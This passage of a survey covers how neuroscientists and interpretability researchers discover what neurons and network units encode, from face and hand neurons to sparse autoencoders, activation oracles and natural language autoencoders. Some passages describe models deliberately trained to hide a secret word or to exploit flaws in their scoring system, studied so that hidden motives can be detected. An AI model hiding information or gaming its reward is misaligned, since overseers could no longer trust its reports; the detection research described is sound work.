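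The hand appeared near the screen by accident, but Gross gives several reasons why his group was ready to take the response seriously. The Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski had predicted that this part of the brain would contain neurons for faces and body parts, and a senior colleague often told stories about patients who could no longer recognise faces. Without those expectations, the team might have attributed the response to movement or arousal. They never explained why toilet brushes were such good stimuli. For 12 years, no other laboratory published an attempt to replicate the main findings. *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) was the first systematic comparison of simple and complex stimuli in this area.

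Even "hand neuron" and "face neuron" were approximate names. Gross reports that each face cell in this area responds to many faces to varying degrees, so the identity of a face must depend on the pattern of activity across many cells.

### How much of V1 was unexplained

By the 2000s, V1 was probably the best-understood part of the cortex, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in two papers published around 2005 that most of its activity was still unexplained. *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen's slides for the earlier paper, gives the calculation.

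It starts with the cells that researchers record. An electrode picks up large cells more easily than small ones, and experimenters tend to move on if a cell is quiet or ignores their stimuli. Olshausen estimates that they miss 5–10% of cells because of weak electrical signals, 5–10% because the cells seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because of low firing rates. Since these groups overlap, he assumes, generously in his view, that researchers have adequately sampled 40% of the population. For those cells, he puts the share of variance in the responses that standard models explain at 30–40%. Multiplying the two gives

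0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

Choosing stimuli by hand is hard to avoid, because nobody can try them all. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 64⁶⁴ possible versions, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Researchers therefore chose bars, spots and gratings (regular stripes), and built their categories around them. Olshausen asks whether the standard division of V1 cells into "simple", "complex" and "hypercomplex" describes real types or only how cells react to bars. He adds that researchers have an incentive to publish only the cases their theory explains.

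When he and his colleagues showed cats films, including *The Big Lebowski*, a standard model fitted to each cell usually predicted its responses badly. For most cells, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was below 0.5, so the model explained less than a quarter of the variance.

The 85% figure is a rough measure of how much neuroscientists don't understand. The calculation treats every unsampled cell as wholly unexplained, although many may behave like the sampled ones. It also equates explained variance with understanding, but a model could predict a cell's responses well without showing what the cell is for. The estimate of missed cells is more useful than the total because it identifies a bias that better recordings could reduce.

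A later survey of the mouse visual cortex reduced this selection bias by recording about 60,000 neurons without selecting the most active ones. According to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, fewer than 10% responded as the textbook model predicts. Of the rest, about two thirds responded reliably to something, though in more specialised ways than expected. The other third, some 18,000 neurons, were active but did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. These results may not hold for cats or monkeys. Some of the 18,000 may also have been responding to the animal's movements or state instead of the images, in which case a larger set of images would not help to explain them.

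### The case for bars and gratings

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that simple stimuli were not to blame. In the older standard model, a simple cell takes a weighted sum of the light in its part of the image and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. A complex cell adds the squares of two such sums, which makes it less sensitive to the exact position of a bar. Researchers had since found that a cell's response often involves more than two sums, adjusts to brightness and contrast, depends on recent stimuli, and weakens when similar patterns surround the one in view. Rust and Movshon point out that all these additions to the model came from experiments with artificial stimuli rather than photographs or films.

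Rust and Movshon also point out that the models tested on films were versions of the older model, so they may have done so badly because they left out effects that researchers already knew about. They note that nobody had shown that natural images produce a response the newer model could not capture. This is limited support for the newer model, because they also acknowledge that no one could yet fit all of it to a single cell, so it had not passed the test either.

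The best argument for designed stimuli is that features in natural images are correlated. In photographs, a horizontal edge often comes with bright sky above and darker ground below. If a neuron fires whenever such an edge appears, a researcher cannot easily tell whether it responds to the edge, the brightness or both. With a designed stimulus, she can vary the edge and keep the brightness constant. A "horse" probe trained on photos of horses in fields is ambiguous in the same way, because it may respond to the horse, the field or both.

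Rust and Movshon therefore recommend natural images for testing a model and artificial ones for building it. They make an exception for areas where nobody yet knows what the cells do, and accept that natural stimuli may be the only way to begin there. The hand neuron falls under this exception, since no series of gratings would have revealed it. In V1, every known addition came from artificial stimuli, but nearly everyone was using them, so this is only modest evidence that they are enough.

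Twenty years later, the two sides are closer. The network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) learned to predict how mouse neurons respond to natural videos, and it then also predicted their responses to artificial patterns such as moving dots and noise. Natural stimuli can therefore support a good general model, although that model needs interpreting too. *Model-optimized stimuli*, the Vision Sciences Society's programme for a 2025 symposium, states that models built on simple stimuli may fail in natural settings, while natural stimuli make it harder to test specific hypotheses.

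Knowing what V1 neurons are tuned to has not settled what V1 is for. Zhaoping (2026), in *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*, argues that one of its main functions is to direct the eyes. Neighbouring V1 neurons tuned to similar features suppress each other, so a tilted bar produces a stronger response among vertical bars than among bars with the same tilt. On her account, the strongest response at each location indicates how much that location attracts the gaze, regardless of which feature produced the response. When monkeys searched for a bar tilted differently from the rest, their eyes moved to it sooner on trials where the initial V1 responses to it were stronger.

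Zhaoping's most striking evidence comes from a visual search task. Finding a letter T among many Ls normally takes longer as the number of Ls grows. If the T is shown to one eye and the Ls to the other, people find the T quickly however many Ls there are, even though they cannot tell which eye received which letter. V1 is the only cortical area where many neurons signal which eye the input came from. A researcher who listed the features she notices in a picture would never have included the eye of origin. The theory as a whole is less secure, because one study Zhaoping cites found signals of this kind in the superior colliculus, a deeper brain structure, well before they appeared in V1.

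### Direction, muscles or dynamics in motor cortex

The motor cortex, which helps to control movement, has been a longer dispute about the right variable. In 1982, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues had monkeys move a handle from a central point in eight directions. Of the 323 cells they studied in detail, 241 (75%) changed their firing in an orderly way with the direction of movement. The firing rate roughly followed a cosine,

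rate = b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the movement and θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction. This is a successful probe in all but name, and it was useful, because engineers could use such cells to steer a cursor.

However, many other variables would produce the same curve. Suppose a cell's firing depends on the force at the hand, through a weighted sum of the force's sideways and forward parts. For a force of size m in direction θ, the rate is

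b + w₁m cos θ + w₂m sin θ = b + k cos(θ − θ₀),

with k = m√(w₁² + w₂²) and θ₀ the direction of the vector (w₁, w₂). The same algebra works for velocity or change of position. Every movement in the experiment started at the same point and had the same length, so all these quantities pointed in roughly the same direction. In 2000, Emanuel Todorov used a model of the arm to argue that cells which simply activate muscles would appear to be tuned to direction and several other features of movement.

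To separate the candidates, a researcher needs cases in which they predict different neural activity. Shinji Kakei, Donna Hoffman and Peter Strick created such cases in 1999 by having a monkey move its wrist with the forearm turned to different positions. Turning the forearm changes which muscles move the hand in a given direction, such as upwards. Of 88 neurons, 28 behaved like muscles and 44 followed the direction of movement in space whichever muscles produced it, so both sides of the dispute had been partly right.

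Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues questioned in 2012 whether the cells represent features of movement at all. They combined the activity of many neurons into a short list of numbers x and fitted an equation for how it changes,

dx/dt = Mx,

where the matrix M was of a kind that produces rotation. During a reach, the combined activity did rotate briefly, even though reaching is not a repetitive movement, and the state of the neurons beforehand largely determined how the rotation began. On this view, a cell's firing is part of a process that generates the movement, and it may not correspond to any one variable that an experimenter could label. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues objected in 2019 that the same analysis finds rotations whenever neurons reach their peaks one after another, which they could do for many reasons. Dropping the list of movement variables had not freed the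 researchers from choosing what to look for, because their equation looked for rotations.

### Evolving images from a neuron's own responses

One way to escape a fixed set of stimuli is to let the neuron's responses determine what it sees next. In 2019, Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues did this in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the area where Gross had found the hand neuron. They used an image generator, a network that turns a code z of 4,096 numbers into a picture G(z), and proceeded as follows:

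1. Start with 40 codes that produce meaningless textures.
2. Show the monkey the 40 pictures, each for about a tenth of a second, and record the neuron's firing rate for each.
3. Keep the ten codes whose pictures produced the strongest responses.
4. Make 30 new codes by mixing pairs of the old ones, favouring those with stronger responses, and changing some of the numbers at random.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set of 40.

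After 150 rounds, the neuron has responded to 6,000 pictures, most of which nobody designed. In 45 of 46 such experiments, the neurons' responses to the generated pictures changed significantly over the rounds, and they usually rose. The final pictures often excited a neuron more than large numbers of photographs had. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others combined shapes, colours and textures in ways that fit no familiar category. A comparison of labelled photographs could not have found these combinations, because they had no label and did not appear in any of the photographs.

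The set of possible stimuli is much larger than before, but still limited. The procedure searches for

arg max over z of f(G(z)),

so it can find only pictures that the generator can produce. That generator had learned from photographs of objects, by reconstructing them from the activations of AlexNet, so it probably favours the shapes and textures that AlexNet responds to. The search can also stop at a picture that is merely better than its neighbours. And it looks only for what excites a neuron, which leaves out whatever suppresses it.

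A person still has to interpret the final picture. In 2022, Alexandra Bardon and colleagues evolved pictures for face neurons and asked people to rate how much these pictures and ordinary photographs looked like faces. Raters gave higher scores to the photographs that excited the neurons more, but low scores to the evolved pictures, even though these excited the neurons strongly. Bardon and colleagues concluded that such cells respond to visual features that are common in faces, rather than to faces as a category. If real faces nearly always have these features, decades of comparing faces with other objects could not have distinguished the two possibilities.

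Edgar Walker, Fabian Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while the mice saw natural images, then trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to find the ideal stimulus for each neuron and showed these stimuli to the same mice. The ideal stimuli excited the neurons more than the control stimuli did. They had complicated shapes that are common in natural scenes and look quite different from the striped patches in textbooks. Hubel and Wiesel's method would have correctly found a preferred orientation for many of these cells, but would have missed these more complicated shapes.

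### Decomposing responses to sounds and photographs

To study the human brain, researchers mostly use functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels. They usually compare two labelled categories, such as music and speech, and look for voxels that respond more to one of them. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it can mix populations that respond most strongly to different categories. Suppose one population responds with strength 10 to speech and 2 to everything else, and another responds with strength 10 to music and 2 to everything else.

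| Voxel | Share of speech population | Share of music population | Response to speech | Response to music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

In the standard comparison, A would look like a speech voxel and B would show only a slight preference for music. But the combination (7/3)B − (4/3)A gives 2 for speech and 10 for music, which is exactly the response of the hidden music population.

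Sam Norman-Haignere, Nancy Kanwisher and Josh McDermott looked for such populations in 2015 without specifying any categories. Ten people listened to 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long, and the researchers arranged the responses of 11,065 voxels in a table D. They then approximated it as

D(sound, voxel) ≈ Σₖ R(sound, k) · W(k, voxel),

where R describes how strongly each hidden component responds to each sound and W describes how much of it each voxel contains. Infinitely many pairs of R and W fit equally well, since a mixture of components can replace the components themselves. To choose one, the researchers assumed that each component is spread unevenly over the brain, strong in a few places and weak in most. Mixing several uneven patterns tends to produce something closer to a bell curve, so they picked the solution whose weights looked least like one.

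Six components accounted for more than 80% of the variation that was consistent between repeated scans. Four mostly followed acoustic properties such as pitch and frequency. Another responded to speech and the last to music, although the analysis used neither label. Earlier comparisons had found only weak or inconsistent preferences for music, probably because music-selective neurons share voxels with other neurons, as in the table above.

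The researchers still chose the 165 sounds, and they recognised the last component as musical from the sounds it responded to. Their assumption about uneven weights may also fail for some populations. In 2022, Norman-Haignere and colleagues played the same sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. They found another component that responded to singing more strongly than its responses to speech and instrumental music could explain. The earlier study had also included songs, but its brain scans were too coarse to separate this response.

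Meenakshi Khosla, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher applied a similar decomposition to vision in 2022, using a public dataset of brain responses from eight volunteers who had each seen thousands of photographs. The analysis recovered components for faces, places, bodies and written words, which researchers had already found using labelled comparisons. It also revealed a component that responded to food. Colour, shape and texture could not explain this response, and the team found the same response in held-out participants and in a second dataset. Vision researchers had rarely included food in the categories they compared, perhaps because a banana, a pizza and a bowl of soup look so different.

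The photographs made this discovery easier. They came from COCO, a collection built around 80 kinds of object, ten of which are foods. No decomposition of these scans could find a brain area that responds selectively to something COCO lacks. Two other teams reported food-selective areas at about the same time, but their main results came from the same photographs and volunteers. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the analysis works, but weaker evidence of how prominent food would be with a different set of images.

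### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks avoid many of these obstacles. They can record every unit, including the quiet ones, so they have no equivalent of Olshausen's missing 60% of cells. The same input gives the same activation each time, and they can calculate exactly how a small change to the input would affect a unit, whereas Ponce and colleagues had to estimate this from thousands of noisy responses. They can also edit any activation and see how the output changes.

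Researchers can give a network any input, but they can't try every input. There are as many possible 8 × 8 patches for a network as for a cat, and even more possible sentences. Someone who records every unit of a language model while it processes film reviews has complete data on a narrow set of stimuli. Single units may also be the wrong thing to record, as the rotated layer of AlexNet showed. A neuron is a separate cell with its own output, whereas researchers have to find the directions in a network's activations.

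Even complete recordings can be misinterpreted. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the microprocessor in early home computers as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall!*. They could observe every transistor and disable each one in turn. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games, although they carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording could recognise the mistake because engineers had designed the chip and knew what its parts were for.

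## Finding concepts without labels

Most methods for discovering concepts follow the same four steps as the study that decomposed brain responses to sounds. The researcher runs unlabelled inputs through the network and collects the activations. She breaks these into parts, looks at the inputs that activate each part most strongly, and only then names the part. She no longer needs a list of concepts, but she still chooses the inputs, the layer and the kind of parts to look for, and she still needs a source for the names.

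### Grouping pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, extended TCAV with a first stage that finds candidate concepts. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

1. Take about 50 images of one class, such as basketball, and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record the activation at one layer.
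3. Sort the segments into clusters with similar activations, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each cluster as a set of examples of one concept, and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception-V3, an image classifier. Removing the five most important concepts from each image made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. For basketball, the highest-ranked concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. In a check of 50 basketball training photos, 48 contained a jersey. A researcher who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" would have missed the jerseys.

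People found the clusters coherent. When shown six segments, they picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less on names, and when participants described a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE needs no concept labels, but it does start from a class. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared several layers before choosing one that handled both textures and objects well. The third step could also miss a rare concept that nobody expected, because it deliberately discards anything that appears in only one or two images.

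Clustering puts each segment in a single group, even if it shows both a dog and some grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They cut crops from the images that a network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and put the crops' activations in a table A with one row per crop. Then they look for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

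½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W.

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop. If the direction for grass is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for dogs is (0, 3, 1), a crop with the activation (2, 3, 2) has a strength of 1 for both. Since concepts can only add to each other, they tend to correspond to recognisable parts.

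Fel and colleagues give the example of a photo of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. Using CRAFT, they traced the mistake mainly to two concepts, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow often wear ski pants, so the mistake is understandable. Someone else might have called the second concept "padded fabric".

Late layers tend to merge concepts that earlier layers keep apart. If a concept makes no sense, a CRAFT user can take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeat the factorisation on them at an earlier layer. The choice of layer therefore matters less, but the user still has to decide how many concepts to extract and which ones to split.

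Other methods look for concepts in the images themselves. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a model to describe unlabelled images in words, rewarding descriptions that fit their own image better than other images. In photos of skin lesions, its concepts picked out coloured calibration patches, which appear mostly beside benign lesions. When the team retrained a classifier without the training photos that had patches, the rate of patch-caused errors on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. Researchers already knew about the patches, so this was mainly a test of the method.

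### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis, the standard way to decompose a table of numbers, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A layer whose activations are 4,096 numbers long therefore has at most 4,096 components. Many researchers suspect that networks encode far more concepts than that, which is possible if only a few are active at a time. To find them all, a method needs a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions.

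A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W h + b), ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ of length 1 and a strength fᵢ on each input. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions to minimise the average of

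‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ.

An invented example with two dimensions and three latents illustrates the trade-off. The latents' directions are (1, 0) for German text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The activation is (3, 4), c is 0 and λ is 0.1.

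| Strengths: German, legal, recipe | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The last row is the best possible solution. It uses one latent instead of two, at slightly less than full strength because the penalty also discourages large values. Principal component analysis could not have produced this dictionary, because its directions must be at right angles and a plane has at most two of these. A German contract might also produce the activation (3, 4), but the objective would still favour "recipe" because it has the smallest total strength. Favouring the smallest total strength is a reasonable guess about how networks work, but it can be wrong in particular cases.

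Many newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths. Researchers then choose k instead of λ.

### Naming latents automatically

A large SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to name. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a language model to name them. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the network and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 40 short passages in which the activating words were marked, and asked what the passages had in common. One latent was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described these as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Naming a million latents this way costs about $200.

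A second step tests the name. In the simplest version, a language model is given only the name and a set of new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. It will miss some activating passages if the name is too narrow and include non-activating ones if the name is too broad. When Paulo and colleagues generated names from only the passages with the strongest activations, the names were precise but often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths could produce names too vague to be useful.

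Some latents are easier to name by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. One made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the passages that activated it had no simple theme. The name based on those passages scored only 0.6 on the test with new passages. A researcher who looked only at inputs might have dismissed this latent as meaningless.

A researcher can only name latents that activate on the text corpus she uses. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated on the research team's main corpus, but only 1% stayed inactive on text closer to the SAE's training data.

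### Models that read activations

Since late 2025, several teams have trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert an activation into the prompt of a fine-tuned language model, the oracle, and ask it a question. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activation.

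The question can be open-ended. In one test, the oracle read activations from models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also looked inside the model. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it from there. But the oracles are often wrong, and their answers rarely express doubt.

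An oracle can also answer many questions by recovering the nearby text from the activation and reasoning from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this with short phrases that a model had written while solving maths problems, such as "That means we only need to". They compared the same phrase after a complete problem and after one with a missing measurement. When asked about missing information, the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases, so it seems to have relied mainly on the phrase itself. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make this text recovery an explicit step. Their system first reconstructs the source text, which a researcher can read, and a separate model then answers questions about it.

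*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) improved the training data and made the oracles' answers less vague, but the answers still often contain made-up details. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only words given in at least 8 of 10 attempts raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases.

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to trace Claude's Russian replies do not require researchers to ask a question about an activation. An NLA encodes the activation as a paragraph of text instead of a list of latents. One language model writes a description z of the activation h, and a second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training rewards both models for reducing the squared distance between h and the rebuilt activation.

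In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The agent identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one. Output from NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, while output from those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

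An NLA can reconstruct activations accurately even when its descriptions are false. Before the main training, both halves of an NLA learn from summaries that Claude writes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these with deliberately false ones for a small Qwen model. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variation in the activations, nearly matching the 70% explained by a normally trained one. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, though the normal NLA's share was also low, at 7.6%. The share was much higher for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, at 64% for claims about themes and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check them by other means.

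*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap between themes and details. The NLA's reconstructor picked an activation's own description over a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true, but some probably contained errors too, which would have made the test harder.

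Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make the answers easier to check by basing them on a short list of concepts. An encoder reduces each token's activation to 16 of 32,768 learned concepts, and a language model, the decoder, has to predict the subsequent text using only those concepts. The decoder later learns to answer questions from the same concepts. When the model under study refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Huang and colleagues could confirm that concepts associated with liability were active. They call this use of the method speculative, and active concepts alone do not prove that liability caused the refusal.

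### Searching a database instead

All these readers require training. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether the training adds anything that a search through stored activations would not find. They built a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text, and gave it to an AI agent called HARP. Given a new activation without its text, the agent works in a loop:

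1. Retrieve the most similar activations from the database and read the passages they came from.
2. Guess a theme that the passages share, such as music.
3. Average the activations that fit the theme to get a direction u.
4. Remove that direction from the activation, as amnesic probing does, and search again with what remains.

Removing the strongest theme lets weaker ones surface. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over each of several hundred legislative summaries and Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for five main concepts. HARP covered the content of the passages 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as an SAE and an activation oracle. It did poorly on the legislation at first because the database contained few legal documents. Adding more fixed the problem, whereas an SAE would need retraining.

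The abstract also reports that HARP is better at uncovering secrets, but this holds for only one of the two tasks. HARP identified the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user 94% of the time, against 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE. For secret words, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and the SAE 51%. Related words, such as "fire" for "flame", count as correct in these scores, so the oracle's 80% is not comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported.

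HARP needed only one search per secret word, which supports Balasubramanian and Feizi's suspicion that trained readers act partly as compressed databases. They did not test NLAs, so it is still unknown whether a search could have found the hidden motive in Anthropic's experiment.

### Features that nobody had listed

In 2021, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues described a family of units in GoogLeNet that respond to fine texture on one side of a small region and a smooth area on the other. They called these units high-low frequency detectors. No concept in Broden resembles this pattern. The researchers found it by generating an image that maximised the response of each unit in the early layers and noticing that several of the images had the same two-sided pattern.

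Further tests supported the description. The photographs that most activated these units often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, and the units responded as expected to artificial patterns. They received input from earlier units that respond most to fine texture on one side, and from units that respond most to smooth areas on the opposite side. Units in later layers combined their output with other cues to detect object boundaries. The team found similar units in other image networks. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in mouse visual cortex with two-part preferences that also seem suited to detecting boundaries between textures. The match is inexact, but the mouse study was not designed to test a claim about GoogLeNet.

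In 2024, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues found the circular code for weekdays without giving their search a list of days. They grouped the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 by how similar their directions were, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for groups whose points formed a shape that they could not split into simpler parts. In one group, the points for the seven days lay around a circle in the order of the week. Other groups gave similar patterns for months and years. Researchers had some reason to expect circles, because the small network trained on addition modulo 113 also used them.

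GPT-2 is bad at calculating with weekdays, so the team tested whether two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such a circle. The team asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle. The answers shifted accordingly. They located the circle in these models by fitting it with labelled days, which they could do because they now knew what to label.

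An SAE gives each latent a single direction, so it has to spread the circle formed by the days of the week over several latents. Someone who had named the latents one at a time would probably have found several about days of the week and missed the circle. Engels and colleagues found it because they suspected that some concepts need more than one direction, and designed their search to find such concepts.

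## The biases of unsupervised methods

Every unsupervised method, including the search that found the weekday circle, relies on assumptions about what form a concept can take. A researcher who works without labels doesn't specify which concepts she expects, but these assumptions still limit what she can find.

### Splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few or weakly active latents. The dictionary that does this best may divide up concepts differently from people. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels nobody disputes. They mainly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models.

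In one of these SAEs, one latent was active on words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". Researchers call this splitting. It does little harm, since both parts are easy to identify, but it makes the number of latents for a concept depend partly on dictionary size. A latent for mathematics in a small SAE may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one.

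Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a latent that was active on most words beginning with S, so anyone who read its examples would have named it "starts with S". But it did not activate on "short". A second latent, active on variants of "short", activated instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, which made up the difference. Switching off this second latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other. When the team removed the S component from its direction beforehand, switching it off had little effect.

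A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is then s + t. The table compares two dictionaries, with a sparsity penalty of 0.1 times the total strength.

| Dictionary | Strengths on "short" | Squared error | Penalty |
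|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 0 and 1.414 | 0 | 0.141 |

The second dictionary rebuilds the activation equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. It also suits an SAE that limits the number of active latents, because it uses one latent instead of two. This works only because "short" always begins with S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the second dictionary could not rebuild those activations. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one and left the other two intact.

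Many concepts have subtypes in this way, as every dog is an animal. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs with more latents or greater sparsity. None of the Gemma SAEs had latents that recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did. This matters for safety because a latent could seem to track deception but not activate on one kind of it. A researcher who read only the passages where the latent is active would miss the gap, because those examples would all be correct.

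### Each architecture assumes a geometry

An SAE also limits which sets of activations a single latent can pick out. In the standard version, a latent is active when w·h + b is positive, so the activations that trigger it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network encoded temperature as a single number, with 0 for cold, 20 for mild and 40 for hot. The value of w·h + b at 20 is the average of its values at 0 and 40. If it is positive for mild weather, it must also be positive for cold or hot weather, so no latent can be active on mild weather alone.

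Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out such limits for three common designs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own activation threshold, but its boundaries are flat, like those of the standard ReLU design. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths, so whether a latent is active depends on the others, which makes the boundaries more flexible. But TopK works best when concepts differ in angle, and it uses the same number of latents for every input, however complicated the concept.

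To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues used artificial clusters of points in place of concepts. The best latents in the standard and JumpReLU SAEs identified a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) if a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, but scored at most about 0.5 if none could. A second test used five clusters that varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

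The team then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents also identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of the standard and JumpReLU SAEs did not. SpaDE was built for such data, so these results do not show that it is the best choice in general. It assumes that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can divide a concept into needless special cases. The results better support the broader claim that changing the architecture can reveal some concepts and hide others.

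Concepts with continuous values cause a related problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, colours and temperatures along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of latents that are active together, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. In practice, the SAEs mixed the two, using many overlapping latents, some narrow and some broad, so the curve was rarely visible in any one of them.

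Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of these curves by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, a method that can miss a curve whose latents point in quite different directions.

The error term, h − ĥ, contains what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so no latent describes it. Researchers often add this error back when they test latents, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model behaves normally. The model can then use uninterpreted information in the error term. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which part of the error did not decompose into linear features, so adding more latents of the same kind may not capture all of it.

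### Common concepts come first

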